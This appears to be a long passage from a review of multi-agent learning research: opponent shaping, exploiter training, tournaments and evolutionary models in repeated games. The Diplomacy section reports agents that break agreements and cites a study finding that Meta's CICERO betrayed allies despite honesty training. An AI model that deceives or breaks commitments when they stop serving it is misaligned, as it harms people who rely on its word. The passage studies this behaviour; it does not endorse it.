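Hutter also started learners close to εGroundedFairBot, with s, u and c at about 95% and d at about 5%. Pairs of naive learners cooperated at first, but their cooperation began to decay after a few hundred updates. The initial degree of reciprocity is about 0.86, so each agent gains by cooperating more, which it can do by cooperating without checking what the opponent will do. As both agents make fewer predictions, their reciprocity falls. Once it drops below the one-third threshold, the agents no longer gain by cooperating, so cooperation decays.

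LOLA learners also became more forgiving than εGroundedFairBot, but they kept predicting each other and were still cooperating when the test ended after 1,000 updates. The shaping term prevented them from drifting into unconditional cooperation.

Hutter next considered the people who deploy these learners. Each person receives the payoff from one final game after 1,000 updates. The table gives the row learner's average payoff over 100 runs of the prisoner's dilemma, with both learners using LOLA.

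| | Opponent's η = 1 | 3 | 10 | 30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| η = 1 | 28.8 | 29.6 | 29.5 | 29.7 |
| η = 3 | 29.4 | 29.8 | 29.1 | 29.6 |
| η = 10 | 29.4 | 28.7 | 29.0 | 27.6 |
| η = 30 | 29.1 | 29.6 | 28.0 | 23.9 |

Choosing η is a much easier game for the people deploying the learners than the original prisoner's dilemma. Setting η to 3 is within the margin of error of the best choice against every opponent in the table, and if both people do so, each gets almost the full 30 for mutual cooperation. Neither has a reason to keep raising η to outdo the other, since a learner with η at 3 gains no advantage over one with η at 1.

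### One learner goes straight and the other swerves

Chicken doesn't become easier in this way. When two naive learners played it, one learned always to go straight and the other always to swerve. Small differences in their starting policies determined which one swerved. Their payoffs averaged 20 each, compared with 30 each if both had swerved.

With opponent-aware learning, one agent can steer the other into yielding. An SOS learner with η = 3 did this to one with η = 1 by reducing towards zero both its probability of making a prediction and its probability of swerving without one. It then went straight whatever the opponent was going to do, so the opponent's best reply was to swerve. In the prisoner's dilemma, by contrast, successful agents made their behaviour depend on the opponent.

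The next table gives the payoffs for people deploying LOLA learners in chicken.

| | Opponent's η = 1 | 3 | 10 | 30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| η = 1 | 22.5 | 9.8 | 40.0 | 39.6 |
| η = 3 | 33.0 | 21.2 | 39.4 | 38.8 |
| η = 10 | 0.0 | 1.0 | 19.9 | 9.8 |
| η = 30 | 0.4 | 1.2 | 29.4 | 19.7 |

Setting η to 3 is again the best or nearly the best choice against every opponent, but this time it succeeds by exploiting them. If both people choose 3, each averages about 21, hardly more than naive learners get against each other. Learners that look much further ahead, with η at 10 or 30, are at a disadvantage against those with η at 1 or 3 because they nearly always yield. Hutter describes the question of when one learner can outmanoeuvre another as open.

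The results above come from the exact versions of LOLA and SOS. With the original first-order versions and a large η, both drivers can end up going straight and getting −30 each. When both are going straight, each driver's own gradient favours swerving, but each also predicts that the other is about to swerve, which makes going straight look better. SOS was meant to prevent this arrogant behaviour, but it only keeps the update from opposing the LookAhead direction, and LookAhead relies on the same mistaken prediction.

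Hutter also reports a comparison of five learners in which choosing a learner was itself a game of chicken. If one person deployed an SOS learner with η at 1, the other did best to deploy one with η at 30, and if the first chose 30, the other did best with 1. If both chose 30, both did very badly.

### When cooperative agents want different things

Agents can fail to coordinate even if neither is trying to exploit the other. Stastny, Lyzhov and colleagues (2021), in *Normative Disagreement as a Challenge for Cooperative AI*, trained agents on a repeated game in which both players want to attend the same concert but disagree about which one:

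| | Bach | Stravinsky |
|---|---|---|
| Bach | 4, 1 | 0, 0 |
| Stravinsky | 0, 0 | 2, 2 |

A fair-minded person could defend any of three agreements. Both players choosing Bach gives the highest total payoff, while both choosing Stravinsky gives the worse-off player the highest possible payoff. Tossing a coin between the two gives expected payoffs of 3 and 1.5, which have the highest product.

Different training runs of LOLA settled on different outcomes. Agents that had trained together did well, but agents from separate runs often failed to coordinate. In the iterated prisoner's dilemma, however, agents from separate runs all cooperated, because there was only one obvious way to do so.

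Reciprocity can make such a disagreement worse. Stastny and colleagues built a version of the Coin Game in which the most productive arrangement benefits one player more than the other. They tested agents with a built-in tit-for-tat rule, some of which aimed for the highest total payoff and others for a more equal division. When the two kinds played each other, an agent sometimes treated its partner's idea of fairness as defection and punished the partner for it.

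The researchers then built agents that could accept more than one standard of fairness and switch when the partner seemed to be following a different one. These agents coordinated much better, as long as they shared at least one standard. But when a flexible agent is paired with a stubborn one, they end up following the stubborn agent's standard. Anyone who expects to meet flexible agents therefore has a reason to deploy a stubborn one. If both sides do this and their agents have different standards, both do badly, as in the game of chicken.

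*Noncooperative Human-AI Agent Dynamics* (2026) reports a similar disadvantage for learners designed to weigh gains and losses as people do. It tested them in battle of the sexes, another game where players want to coordinate but prefer different outcomes. Most pairs moved towards an equilibrium that favoured one side, and these learners never did better than an opponent of a different kind.

### Agreements that bind everyone or no one

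One way to avoid a race to commit is to make commitments take effect only if everyone accepts them. In *Learning to Negotiate via Voluntary Commitment* (2025), agents learn what joint plan to propose, whether to commit to it, and how to act if there is no agreement. The environment enforces the plan only if every agent commits, so no agent can gain by committing first.

The agents still need a plan that they all prefer to having no agreement. In *Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements*, Sauerberg and Oesterheld (2026) point out that there may be no such plan in the game of chicken, because if each driver expects the other to swerve, neither will accept a compromise.

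Their solution is to improve every outcome without deciding who should yield. In their example, if one driver goes straight and the other swerves, the first gets 5 and the second gets 1. The second driver can also concede, which gives that driver 0 and the first driver 8. The second driver would never normally concede, because swerving always gives that driver more. But conceding produces the highest total, 8, which the drivers can share if they can make binding payments. They agree in advance how their written choices will determine what they actually do, then write down "straight" or "swerve" as they would in the original game.

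| Written choices (first, second) | Original payoffs | New payoffs | What the drivers do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straight, straight | −9, −9 | −2, −2 | Crash with probability 5/12, otherwise both swerve |
| Straight, swerve | 5, 1 | 5, 3 | Second concedes and receives 3 |
| Swerve, straight | 1, 5 | 3, 5 | Second concedes and receives 5 |
| Swerve, swerve | 3, 3 | 4, 4 | Second concedes and receives 4 |

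Every new payoff is half the original plus 2.5, so the drivers' incentives are the same as before. Nobody does worse in any row. Sauerberg and Oesterheld found that allowing payments made improvements of this kind considerably more common in randomly generated games. *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (2024) explores how agents that can inspect each other's workings might also limit the losses from failing to coordinate.

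The guarantee depends on the players treating the two games alike. That assumption seems reasonable for players who reason about their incentives, but it may not hold for learning algorithms. For the LOLA learners in Hutter's experiments, halving every payoff has the same effect as halving both the actual and the assumed step size. Since the assumed step size affects who yields in chicken, those learners might play the improved game differently from the original.

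### Making, breaking and punishing agreements in Diplomacy

In the board game Diplomacy, seven players compete for control of Europe. They negotiate before each round of simultaneous moves, but the rules don't force them to keep their promises. In *Negotiation and honesty in artificial intelligence methods*, Kramár, Eccles and colleagues (2022) started with agents that had learned to play without communicating, first by imitating people and then by reinforcement learning. The researchers froze the agents' networks and added procedures for making agreements about the next turn. In one version, two players could only agree not to attack each other, while in the other they could agree on every move each would make.

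To find a good agreement, an agent simulates the next turn under various possible contracts. When contracts are detailed, it looks for one with a high product of the two players' gains over having no agreement. All the negotiators use the same standard, which removes much of the disagreement that Stastny and colleagues studied. While agreements were binding, negotiators using detailed contracts won up to 2.49 times as often as silent agents, and those using peace agreements won up to 1.56 times as often.

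Kramár and colleagues then allowed some agents to break their agreements. The more sophisticated type of deviator chose its best move assuming that its partner would keep the agreement, and it won two or three times as often as the honest negotiators. Meta's CICERO, a Diplomacy agent that negotiates in ordinary language, behaved similarly, although its developers had tried to make it honest. *AI Deception* (2023) examined transcripts of its games and found that it betrayed allies when the alliance no longer helped it win.

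The researchers tried two kinds of agent as defences. The first stopped negotiating with any player that had broken an agreement with it, which greatly reduced the deviators' advantage and sometimes reversed it. The second, a sanctioning agent, responded to a broken agreement by spending the rest of the game trying to maximise its own chance of winning minus the deviator's. When sanctioning agents outnumbered deviators, they won much more often than the deviators did.

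A more patient deviator could still gain a little. Kramár and colleagues tuned one against six sanctioning agents so that it broke an agreement only when the immediate gain was large and the other players had become too weak to retaliate effectively. With peace agreements, it kept 99.8% of its promises. In the games where it broke one, the break came at turn 82 and the game ended at turn 101, on average. It won about 53% of those games, but over all games it won only 1.7% more often than the sanctioning agents. With detailed contracts, its advantage was 1.0%.

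The sanctions require commitment, because an agent trying to hurt a deviator is no longer simply maximising its own chance of winning. Kramár and colleagues programmed this behaviour, so the experiment shows that punishment deters breaches but not that agents would learn to punish. They also found that the population of sanctioning agents was only close to an equilibrium. Punishing puts an agent at a disadvantage when other players break their agreements, so an agent that kept learning might stop doing it.

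## Retraining against learned reciprocators: drift and trained exploiters

Unlike the programmed sanctioning agents in Diplomacy, agents that learned to punish can stop punishing if their training continues, even when no opponent is trying to exploit them. An opponent can also be trained against their policy until it finds a weakness to exploit.

### How punishment falls out of use

Wolfe and Plotkin's simplified dilemma, in which cooperating costs c and gives the other player b, shows how agents can lose the habit. As before, p and q are an agent's probabilities of cooperating after cooperation and after defection, and r = p − q is its degree of reciprocity. If x₂ is the share of rounds in which agent 2 cooperates, the formulas for agent 1's payoff gradient simplify to

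gradient for p₁ = x₂ (b r₂ − c) / (1 − r₁r₂)

gradient for q₁ = (1 − x₂)(b r₂ − c) / (1 − r₁r₂).

Training therefore adjusts each response in proportion to how often the agent uses it. If agent 2 always cooperates, the gradient for q₁ is zero, so training does not correct changes in agent 1's response to defection. Noise in the updates can change that response, as can training on other situations if one neural network produces all the responses. This is probably why the LOQA agents became less likely to retaliate after long training. *Emergence and suppression of cooperation by action visibility in transparent games* makes a similar point about evolving strategies, where a response that players almost never use can take especially long to reach its best value.

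Occasional errors restore the gradient, but in favour of forgiveness. Two tit-for-tat players who make mistakes at the same small rate end up cooperating only half the time, because each mistake sets off a long run of retaliation. As long as agent 2's degree of reciprocity is above c/b, agent 1 gains by forgiving more. With b = 1, c = 0.5 and one mistake per hundred actions, the gradient for forgiveness is about 6 for a pair of tit-for-tat players. It falls to about 0.01 once both forgive 30% of defections, partly because each then defects in only 3% of rounds. Training therefore raises forgiveness quickly at first, then has little control over it.

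The pressure to forgive disappears when q reaches 1 − c/b. An agent that always returns cooperation then has a degree of reciprocity of c/b, so every strategy earns its opponent the same payoff. If the agent forgives more than this, the opponent gains by cooperating less. Most of the opponent's rounds follow cooperation, so the largest change in its play is that it starts defecting against a player who has just cooperated.

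This balance is fragile. Wolfe and Plotkin proved that if a population of learners with equal learning rates becomes slightly too forgiving, it never returns to the balance point. In simulations, it went on to defect unconditionally. They also randomly disturbed populations with equal rates and populations with varied rates, 500 times each. Those with equal rates never recovered, while those with varied rates always did, again because slow learners kept their reciprocity. A pair of agents has no such group of slow learners. Hutter's naive learners also drifted from reciprocity towards unconditional cooperation and then stopped cooperating, although the LOLA learners kept cooperating for the whole test.

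### Forgiving more than one defection in three

The exact limit depends on the payoffs. Suppose an agent always cooperates after cooperation and forgives a defection with probability q. With the usual payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0 and no discounting, an opponent that always cooperates gets 3 a round.

An opponent that alternates between defecting and cooperating does the following. Whenever it defects, it has just cooperated, so the agent cooperates and the opponent gets 5. Whenever it cooperates, it has just defected, so it gets 3 if the agent forgives and 0 otherwise. Its average is

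(5 + 3q) / 2,

which is more than 3 if q is above one third. An opponent that always defects gets 5q + (1 − q), or 1 + 4q, which is more than 3 only if q is above one half.

An agent that forgives 40% of defections is therefore safe from a constant defector, which would average 2.6. But an alternator can exploit it, averaging 3.1 and leaving the agent with 2.1. *Crosstalk in concurrent repeated games impedes direct reciprocity* calculates the most generous policy that can still resist a single constant defector. In a game where cooperation has a fixed cost c and benefit b, this standard also protects against alternation, since both limits are 1 − c/b. With payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, some policies that meet the standard can still be exploited by a cleverer opponent, and these policies would also pass any experiment that tests only against constant defection.

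Too much forgiveness can lead to exploitation rather than mutual defection. *Emergence of Exploitation as Symmetry Breaking in Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma* (2019) describes simulated learners that begin by punishing each other and moving towards cooperation. One then becomes too cooperative to punish the other, which switches to defection, and the first responds by cooperating even more. Agents can also move away from tit-for-tat without harm, as Meulemans and colleagues' agents did in mixed groups.

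### Training against a best response

LOLA and POLA anticipate only a few of the opponent's learning steps, and second-order LOLA only adds another level of this anticipation. An opponent that trains for much longer may find a reply that these methods don't account for. *Best Response Shaping* (Aghajohari, Cooijmans and colleagues, 2024) therefore trains an agent against an opponent, called the detective, that approximates the best response to the agent's current policy.

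The detective is a neural network that can query the agent's policy. Before moving, it simulates each of its available actions, followed by a few random ones, and records how well it does against the agent. It trains against many earlier versions of the agent, with some noise added to their weights, so it learns to adapt to the policy it faces. The agent's update combines the ordinary policy gradient with a term that moves the agent towards policies that lead the detective to act in the agent's favour. This makes the agent a Stackelberg leader, with the detective as its follower.

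In a six-round prisoner's dilemma, an exact search replaced the detective. It tries every sequence of actions the opponent could take against the agent and picks the one that pays the opponent most. The agent's update covers its responses on every branch, including those that follow defections the opponent decided against. Punishment therefore stays in training even if the opponent never provokes it, which removes one cause of drift. The agent learned tit-for-tat. (Against exact tit-for-tat, the search would still defect in the sixth round, when it is too late to retaliate.)

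That result depended on an extra training term in which the agent plays a copy of itself. Without it, the agent learned to defect in the first round and copy the opponent after that. Each player gets −1 for mutual cooperation and −2 for mutual defection; when only one defects, the defector gets 0 and the cooperator −3. With these payoffs, the opponent's best reply is to accept the opening loss and cooperate until the last round. The agent then totals −7, compared with −8 for tit-for-tat. But two copies of this agent defect in every round. When the researchers used exact gradients instead of sampled play, the agent learned extortion.

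Aghajohari and colleagues proved that in symmetric games, adding the extra term is equivalent to training both copies on the sum of their rewards. A naive learner in self-play treats its copy's policy as fixed, while this update also accounts for how the copy's policy changes. The agent's cooperation with itself is therefore weak evidence about self-interested learners. One can test separately whether the finished policy makes cooperation the best reply for another agent.

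The researchers did this in the Coin Game with Monte Carlo tree search, which chooses each move by simulating many continuations against the agent. The search cooperated fully with the Best Response Shaping agents. Against POLA agents, it earned more by sometimes defecting than it could have by cooperating. The table gives the agents' average returns against two other opponents.

| Agent | Against itself | Against a constant defector |
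|---|---|---|
| Best Response Shaping | 0.33 | −0.11 |
| POLA | 0.23 | −0.03 |
| Unconditional cooperator | 0.34 | −0.31 |

POLA looks tougher in the last column, but the search exploited it. Games between POLA and Best Response Shaping agents suggest why. After cooperating while their opponent defected, POLA agents defected next in only 22 of 72 cases (31%), compared with 798 of 950 (84%) for Best Response Shaping agents. POLA agents punished constant defection well but let most isolated defections pass, much like the agent that forgives 40% of the time.

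These results come from three training runs of the new method and six of POLA. The search is only approximate, so a stronger opponent might still find a weakness. But the search is a harder test than the one in *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models*, where a naive learner failed to exploit a frozen model. A naive learner changes its policy in small steps and can get stuck before it finds the best reply.

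Other work supports training against an opponent that learns. *Learning to Contest* (2026) trained cooperative agents for groups of six and measured how much a best-responding free-rider could gain, on a scale where 1 means no advantage. The free-rider scored 1.8 to 2.2 against agents that had trained with fixed opponents. Three ways of training against a learned exploiter each reduced this to about 1.2 to 1.5. A lone free-rider gained the most, while groups of two or more gained almost nothing because they left fewer cooperators to exploit.

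### DUOS, a learned rule for changing one's policy

If an agent keeps learning, an exploiter can target how it learns. Lee and colleagues trained such exploiters against DUOS (Discovered Update Rule for Opponent Shaping).

In the prisoner's dilemma, DUOS starts with a random memory-one policy and plays a match of 20 rounds. A second neural network then decides how to change the policy. For each of the five situations the policy covers, this network reads how often the situation arose, how often the opponent cooperated in it, DUOS's own probability of cooperating and its average reward. It also remembers earlier matches and knows DUOS's own payoffs. It doesn't see the opponent's policy, payoffs or learning rule. For each situation it produces a number y between −1 and 1, and the probability p of cooperating changes by

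log[p / (1 − p)] ← log[p / (1 − p)] + y.

If p is 0.5, for example, a y of 1 raises it to about 0.73. DUOS then plays the next match with the new policy.

The second network is the learning rule. Lee and colleagues trained it to maximise DUOS's average return over a lifetime of 100 matches. They added random noise to the changes it proposed and reinforced those that led to higher returns later. They gave 40% of the training weight to self-play, 40% to naive learners, and 10% each to near-constant cooperators and near-constant defectors. Weis and colleagues' agents fell back into defection without such variety.

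The researchers then ran six rounds of exploiter training. In each round, they froze the rule and trained a new exploiter to earn as much as possible against it over a lifetime. Unlike ordinary opponents, the exploiter could see DUOS's current policy before choosing its own for the next match. The researchers then trained the rule for another 200 steps against a new mixture of opponents. Exploiters from this and earlier rounds made up 30% of the mixture, with the most weight on the combination that earlier versions of the rule had handled worst. Another 30% was self-play, 25% was naive learners, and the remaining 15% was mostly fixed policies such as tit-for-tat and Pavlov.

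### Exploitation that depends on a changing policy

When DUOS met a naive learner, both players began by cooperating in about half the rounds. Over 50 matches, the learner's cooperation rate rose to 92.9% and DUOS's fell to 16.4%. DUOS was then earning 4.39 a round, more than the 3 it would have earned from mutual cooperation.

The researchers then replayed these lifetimes with DUOS frozen at its final policy from the first match on. By the end, the learner cooperated in only 14.1% of rounds, and DUOS earned 1.37 a round. So DUOS's final policy can't teach a naive learner to cooperate, and DUOS gets that cooperation by changing its policy as the learner changes.

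By contrast, Meulemans and colleagues' frozen extortioners still led new learners to cooperate. DUOS's learner averaged 0.90 a round over its lifetime, less than the 1 it could have guaranteed by always defecting, so learning slowly left it worse off, as it did the learners that faced SHAPER. If DUOS is committed to anything, it is to its update rule, which stays fixed however the opponent responds.

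Two copies of DUOS, by contrast, were cooperating in 99.8% of rounds by the end of a lifetime, and copies from separate training runs followed a similar path. But self-play training credited each copy with the pair's average return, so a copy that gained 2 by defecting while its partner lost 3 was worse off. The rule therefore had a direct incentive to cooperate with itself, as the Best Response Shaping agents did. The high rate of cooperation also doesn't show how one copy would respond if the other defected.

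### First place with six losses

Lee and colleagues entered DUOS in a prisoner's dilemma tournament in which each pair of methods played lifetimes of 50 matches. The table shows average rewards per round. M-FOS-H is a version of M-FOS given only the history of play, and these versions of LOLA and POLA had to infer the opponent's policy from its actions.

| Opponent | DUOS's reward | Opponent's reward |
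|---|---|---|
| Naive learner | 3.96 | 0.90 |
| LOLA | 2.58 | 2.76 |
| Reciprocator | 2.53 | 1.82 |
| SHAPER | 1.93 | 2.13 |
| M-FOS-H | 1.83 | 2.09 |
| M-FOS | 1.73 | 2.00 |
| COALA-PG | 1.61 | 1.62 |
| POLA | 1.28 | 1.48 |

DUOS scored less than its opponent in six of the eight pairings, but its average of 2.18 was the highest in the tournament, ahead of LOLA's 1.96. Tit-for-tat won Axelrod's tournaments in the same way. A player can lose narrowly to nearly everyone and still do well if its games produce higher scores than its rivals' games. Much of DUOS's lead comes from its games against the naive learner. Excluding that opponent from every method's average cuts DUOS's lead over LOLA from 0.22 to about 0.10, though DUOS still comes first.

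M-FOS and SHAPER did worse here than against naive learners, the only opponents they had trained on. Their weakness is clearest in chicken, where each player gets 3 if both swerve and 0 if both go straight. If only one swerves, that player gets 1 and the other gets 4. Naive learners swerve, so M-FOS and SHAPER learned to go straight and earned about 3.9 a round against them. DUOS, using the rule it had learned in the prisoner's dilemma, didn't swerve either. When DUOS played M-FOS, DUOS got 0.11 a round and M-FOS got 0.30. The result with SHAPER was similar.

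DUOS would have scored higher by yielding. A separate version trained on chicken swerved for M-FOS and got 0.98 a round. In a tournament without SHAPER, its average score rose from 1.81 to 2.11, but it fell from first place to third because yielding raised M-FOS's average from 1.60 to 2.31. A policy that yields to stubborn opponents also gives people a reason to use them against it, and this version was much easier to exploit. A new exploiter earned 0.89 more per round against it than tit-for-tat did, compared with 0.02 more against the version that wouldn't yield.

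### What exploiter training added

To measure the effect of the exploiter rounds, Lee and colleagues trained new exploiters against two versions of the rule, one from before those rounds and one from after. They compared each exploiter's earnings with those of a standard policy, which was tit-for-tat in the prisoner's dilemma and random play in matching pennies. In matching pennies, the exploiter's advantage fell from 0.376 to 0.144 per round of the game, with a drop in all ten comparisons. DUOS won three of its six pairings in that game before the exploiter rounds and all six afterward.

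Matching pennies, however, offers no gains from cooperation. In the prisoner's dilemma, the exploiter's advantage fell from 0.106 to 0.078, a change well within the margin of error, and DUOS's tournament score barely changed. Encouragingly, the advantage was already small before the exploiter rounds, so they don't explain why it is small. Even an opponent that could see DUOS's policy and had trained to exploit it did little better than tit-for-tat.

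DUOS was less successful in the Coin Game, where it finished third of five. Its rule there can only scale an ordinary policy-gradient step, and it learned to leave the step almost unchanged, so in effect it became a naive learner.

The tournament also left out LOQA and Advantage Alignment, both described earlier. Lee and colleagues tried to reproduce each method's published results before entering it, and these two failed. LOQA matched its published prisoner's dilemma policy in one of three runs with the paper's settings and in none of three with the released code's settings. Advantage Alignment failed in all six runs, although the researchers had to rebuild it because no code was available for that experiment. These attempts used the prisoner's dilemma and don't test either method's results in larger games.

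A reconstruction of COALA-PG, which also had no released code, learned to shape naive learners as reported but failed to reproduce the training in mixed groups. Meulemans and colleagues found that extortion turned into cooperation in mixed groups with recurrent networks, so their result needs independent replication. LOLA and M-FOS came close to their published scores in the prisoner's dilemma.

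## Evolutionary simulations of competing strategies and learning rules

A policy that resists a trained exploiter can still disappear from a population if its rivals earn more on average and others copy them. Evolutionary simulations track which policies, usually called strategies in this field, spread through a population. Most select among fixed strategies, which individuals don't adjust from experience. A few select among learning rules, which individuals use to revise their strategies as they play.

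### How a population model works

Each individual in a population of N has a strategy and earns an average payoff against the others. In a common type of model, two random individuals, A and B, compare payoffs at each step, and A copies B's strategy with probability

1 / (1 + exp[σ(π_A − π_B)]).

Here π_A and π_B are the average payoffs of A and B, and σ is the strength of selection. A copies B with probability 1/2 if σ is zero, and almost never copies someone who earns less if σ is large. Another model, the Moran process, picks a parent with probability proportional to its payoff and replaces a random individual with the parent's offspring.

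Occasionally, a mutant appears with a new strategy. In a population of size N, a mutant that earns exactly as much as everyone else takes over with probability 1/N, so selection favours a mutant if its probability of taking over is higher than 1/N. Agents in these models don't have to look ahead. The copying process is the outer optimiser, and it responds to average payoffs across the population rather than to who wins each match.

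### Why extortion dies out

*Evolutionary instability of Zero Determinant strategies demonstrates that winning isn't everything* (Adami and Hintze, 2012) studies a zero-determinant player that holds its opponent's average payoff at 2, whatever the opponent does. With the usual payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, this player and Pavlov earn the following per round.

| | Against the zero-determinant player | Against Pavlov |
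|---|---|---|
| Zero-determinant player | 2 | 2.45 |
| Pavlov | 2 | 3 |

When a zero-determinant player meets a Pavlov player, it earns 2.45 and the Pavlov player earns 2. Two zero-determinant players earn only 2 each against each other, while two Pavlov players each earn more than 2.45. Pavlov therefore has the higher average payoff in any mixture of the two strategies, and it drove the zero-determinant players to extinction.

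Extortioners do even worse against each other, earning only 1 each. In the earlier example with an extortion factor of 3, a lone extortioner among unconditional cooperators averages 3.73 while the cooperators earn about 3, so extortion spreads. As extortioners become common, they meet each other more often and earn 1 in those games, while a cooperator still gets 1.91 against an extortioner. The two types balance when four ninths of the population are extortioners, and everyone then averages about 2.5. A constant defector would average 3.2 in that population, so the balance breaks down once one appears.

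Extortion can succeed in tiny populations. In a population of two, neither strategy plays against itself, so one individual can get ahead by lowering the other's payoff, even if it also lowers its own. Hilbe, Nowak and Sigmund (2012), in *The Evolution of Extortion in Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma Games*, found that Pavlov always earns more than an extortioner with factor χ once the population is larger than 1 + χ, so five individuals are enough when χ is 3. When mutants could have any memory-one strategy, selection favoured extortion only in populations of about ten or fewer.

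Extortioners can still help cooperation get started. Pavlov has trouble invading a population of constant defectors because it cooperates with them every other round. Extortioners earn the same as defectors when the two play each other, so they can become common by chance. Once defectors are rare, Pavlov can replace the extortioners. In their 2013 work on extortion and compliance, Hilbe and colleagues again found that extortioners were a temporary stage in large populations, this time between selfish strategies and generous ones.

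Whether extortion survives also depends on how players update their strategies. Szolnoki and Perc (2014), in *Defection and extortion as unexpected catalysts of unconditional cooperation in structured populations*, simulated players on a network who interacted only with their neighbours. Extortion always died out when players copied their neighbours, but it could survive alongside four other strategies when players considered what a new strategy would earn them against their current neighbours.

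Extortioners also avoid their main weakness if they come from a separate population and never meet each other. Hilbe and colleagues modelled hosts playing against symbionts, the organisms that live inside them. Neither could extort the other when both evolved at the same speed, but when the symbionts evolved faster, the hosts came to extort them and took more than 90% of the gains from cooperation. The slower-evolving hosts had the same advantage as a COALA-PG agent, which also updates less often than its naive opponent.

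### When generous strategies spread

A player can also use a zero-determinant strategy to take the larger share of any loss. Stewart and Plotkin (2013), in *From extortion to generosity, evolution in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma*, call such strategies generous. Let R be the payoff for mutual cooperation, L_Y the amount by which the generous player's average falls short of R, and L_X the same shortfall for its opponent. A generous strategy enforces

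L_X = k L_Y, with k between 0 and 1.

Suppose everyone in a large population plays the generous strategy Y, and a mutant X appears. If selection is weak, it does not favour the mutant as long as

2s_XY + s_XX ≤ 2s_YY + s_YX,

where s_XY is X's average payoff against Y, and so on. The generous players earn R among themselves, and mutants can't average more than R against each other. Even in that best case for the mutant, the condition reduces to 2L_X ≥ L_Y, so k must be at least one half. In a population of N, the exact threshold is (N + 1)/(2N − 1), which is 0.58 for ten individuals and 1 for two.

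A generous player can therefore lose to every defector it meets and still resist replacement, as long as each defector loses at least half as much as the generous player does. The most generous program in the experiment with human players would not meet this condition, because its opponents lost only a third as much as it did.

Stewart and Plotkin also started populations of 100 with extortionate strategies, and these evolved towards generosity when only zero-determinant mutants were allowed. When any memory-one strategy could appear, populations that weren't very small spent over 100 times longer near the robust generous strategies than they would have by chance. These strategies make up a very small part of all memory-one strategies, so this doesn't mean that populations were generous most of the time. Pavlov often did well too. Which strategy did best depended on population size, the mutation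 rate and the available rivals, and generous strategies did particularly well when mutations were frequent.

A contest between two fixed strategies can give a misleading picture of what happens when new ones appear. Adami and Hintze studied a zero-determinant strategy that narrowly outcompetes a certain forgiving cooperator, earning 2.125 against it while the cooperator earns 2.11 against another copy of itself. But when they started a population with the zero-determinant strategy and let its probabilities mutate, the population evolved into that cooperator. Most mutants of a zero-determinant strategy no longer satisfy the equation that defines it, and they do poorly.

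Adami and Hintze also calculated what would happen if zero-determinant players could recognise and cooperate with each other. These players would then take over from constant defectors if they made up more than 20% of the starting population. If their opponents also learned to recognise each other, the zero-determinant players would need to start with more than 69%.

### Strategies trained on a tournament

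Simple memory-one strategies don't always beat more complex ones. In *Reinforcement Learning Produces Dominant Strategies for the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma*, Harper, Knight and colleagues (2017) trained lookup tables, small neural networks and other kinds of policy, mostly with genetic algorithms, to earn a high average payoff against a large collection of opponents. They then entered the trained strategies in a tournament with 176 entrants and 200-round matches, and repeated the tournament 50,000 times.

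Trained strategies took the first eleven places. The best had an average payoff of 2.955 a round, compared with 2.857 for the best human-designed strategy. Yet the winner outscored only about 48 of its 175 opponents. A constant defector outscored about 162 and one extortioner about 151, but neither came near the top in average payoff. The best strategies never defected first and quickly learned to retaliate. Training for a high average payoff did not produce extortion, possibly because some opponents never cooperate again after a defection.

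The tournament favoured the trained strategies, because they had trained against most of the entrants. The ranking also changed when 5% of actions were flipped at random. A human-designed strategy that allows for mistakes came first, followed by two strategies trained with noise, and the previous winner fell out of the top fifteen.

Knight, Harper and colleagues (2017), in *Evolution Reinforces Cooperation with the Emergence of Self-Recognition Mechanisms*, put many of these strategies into Moran processes. They paired 164 strategies against each other in populations of 2 to 14. A mutant with no advantage takes over a population of 14 about 7% of the time. The best invader, which had been trained for tournament payoffs, took over more than 21% of the time on average.

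Other strategies resisted invasion best, including TF1 and TF2, which Knight and colleagues had trained to take over populations in which they started as half the members. Without being programmed to, both learned a handshake, a fixed opening sequence that lets copies recognise each other. TF1 cooperates twice and then defects, and afterwards cooperates only if its opponent opened the same way. In populations of 14, TF1 and TF2 each resisted a single invader more than 99% of the time, as did a human-designed strategy with a handshake.

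The defection in a handshake provokes opponents that would otherwise have cooperated. TF1 came only 46th as an invader in populations of 14. Extortion was much less successful. One extortionate strategy came 16th as an invader in populations of two but 145th in populations of 14. Knight and colleagues ran these contests without noise and suggest that noise might make handshakes less reliable.

### A learning rule that also weighs fairness

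Selection can also act on how individuals learn. McAvoy and colleagues (2022) compared two learning rules that both try small random changes to a memory-one policy. The selfish rule, described earlier, keeps a change if the learner's own payoff rises. The alternative is called fairness-mediated team learning. It sometimes keeps a change if the two players' total payoff rises, and sometimes only if the difference between their payoffs shrinks. It uses the total with probability

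ω = exp(−(π_X − π_Y)² / 2σ²),

where π_X and π_Y are the players' current payoffs and σ sets the learner's tolerance of inequality. In the prisoner's dilemma, σ was 0.1. The learner then always looks at the total when payoffs are equal, does so 61% of the time when they differ by 0.1, and almost never does so when they differ by 0.3.

The table summarises how pairs of learners fared. In some versions of a game, the players do best by taking turns, with one cooperating in even rounds and the other in odd rounds. Stag hunt and chicken are defined as before. In the hero game, a kind of battle of the sexes, players want to choose different actions but disagree about who should choose which.

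| Game | Two selfish learners | One selfish, one fairness learner |
|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | Mostly defect | Mostly cooperate |
| Prisoner's dilemma, taking turns is best | Mostly defect | Mostly take turns |
| Stag hunt | Can get stuck on hare | Get stuck less often |
| Chicken, both swerving is best | Often one always yields | Mostly both swerve |
| Chicken, taking turns is best | High total, often unequal | Mostly take turns |
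| Hero game | High total, often unequal | Take turns |

In the ordinary prisoner's dilemma, a fairness learner paired with a selfish learner escaped mutual defection even when both started by always defecting. Their payoffs are equal when both defect, so the fairness learner tries to increase the total payoff and begins to cooperate occasionally. This lowers its own payoff and raises its partner's. As the gap grows, it favours changes that protect it from exploitation, and its cooperation becomes conditional. Once its policy makes cooperation the partner's best reply, the selfish learner learns to cooperate too.

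A selfish learner can't begin this process, because it rejects any change that lowers its payoff against its partner's current policy. The fairness learner doesn't simply maximise its own payoff. It accepts an immediate loss that changes what its partner learns, and can end up earning more as a result. The effect is similar to opponent shaping, although the rule contains no model of the opponent's learning.

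Both parts of the rule are necessary. Learners that optimized only the total payoff cooperated unconditionally, and selfish partners exploited them. Those that optimized only fairness reached equal but low payoffs. Learners that combined fairness with self-interest did about as well as selfish learners.

### When selection removes selfish learners

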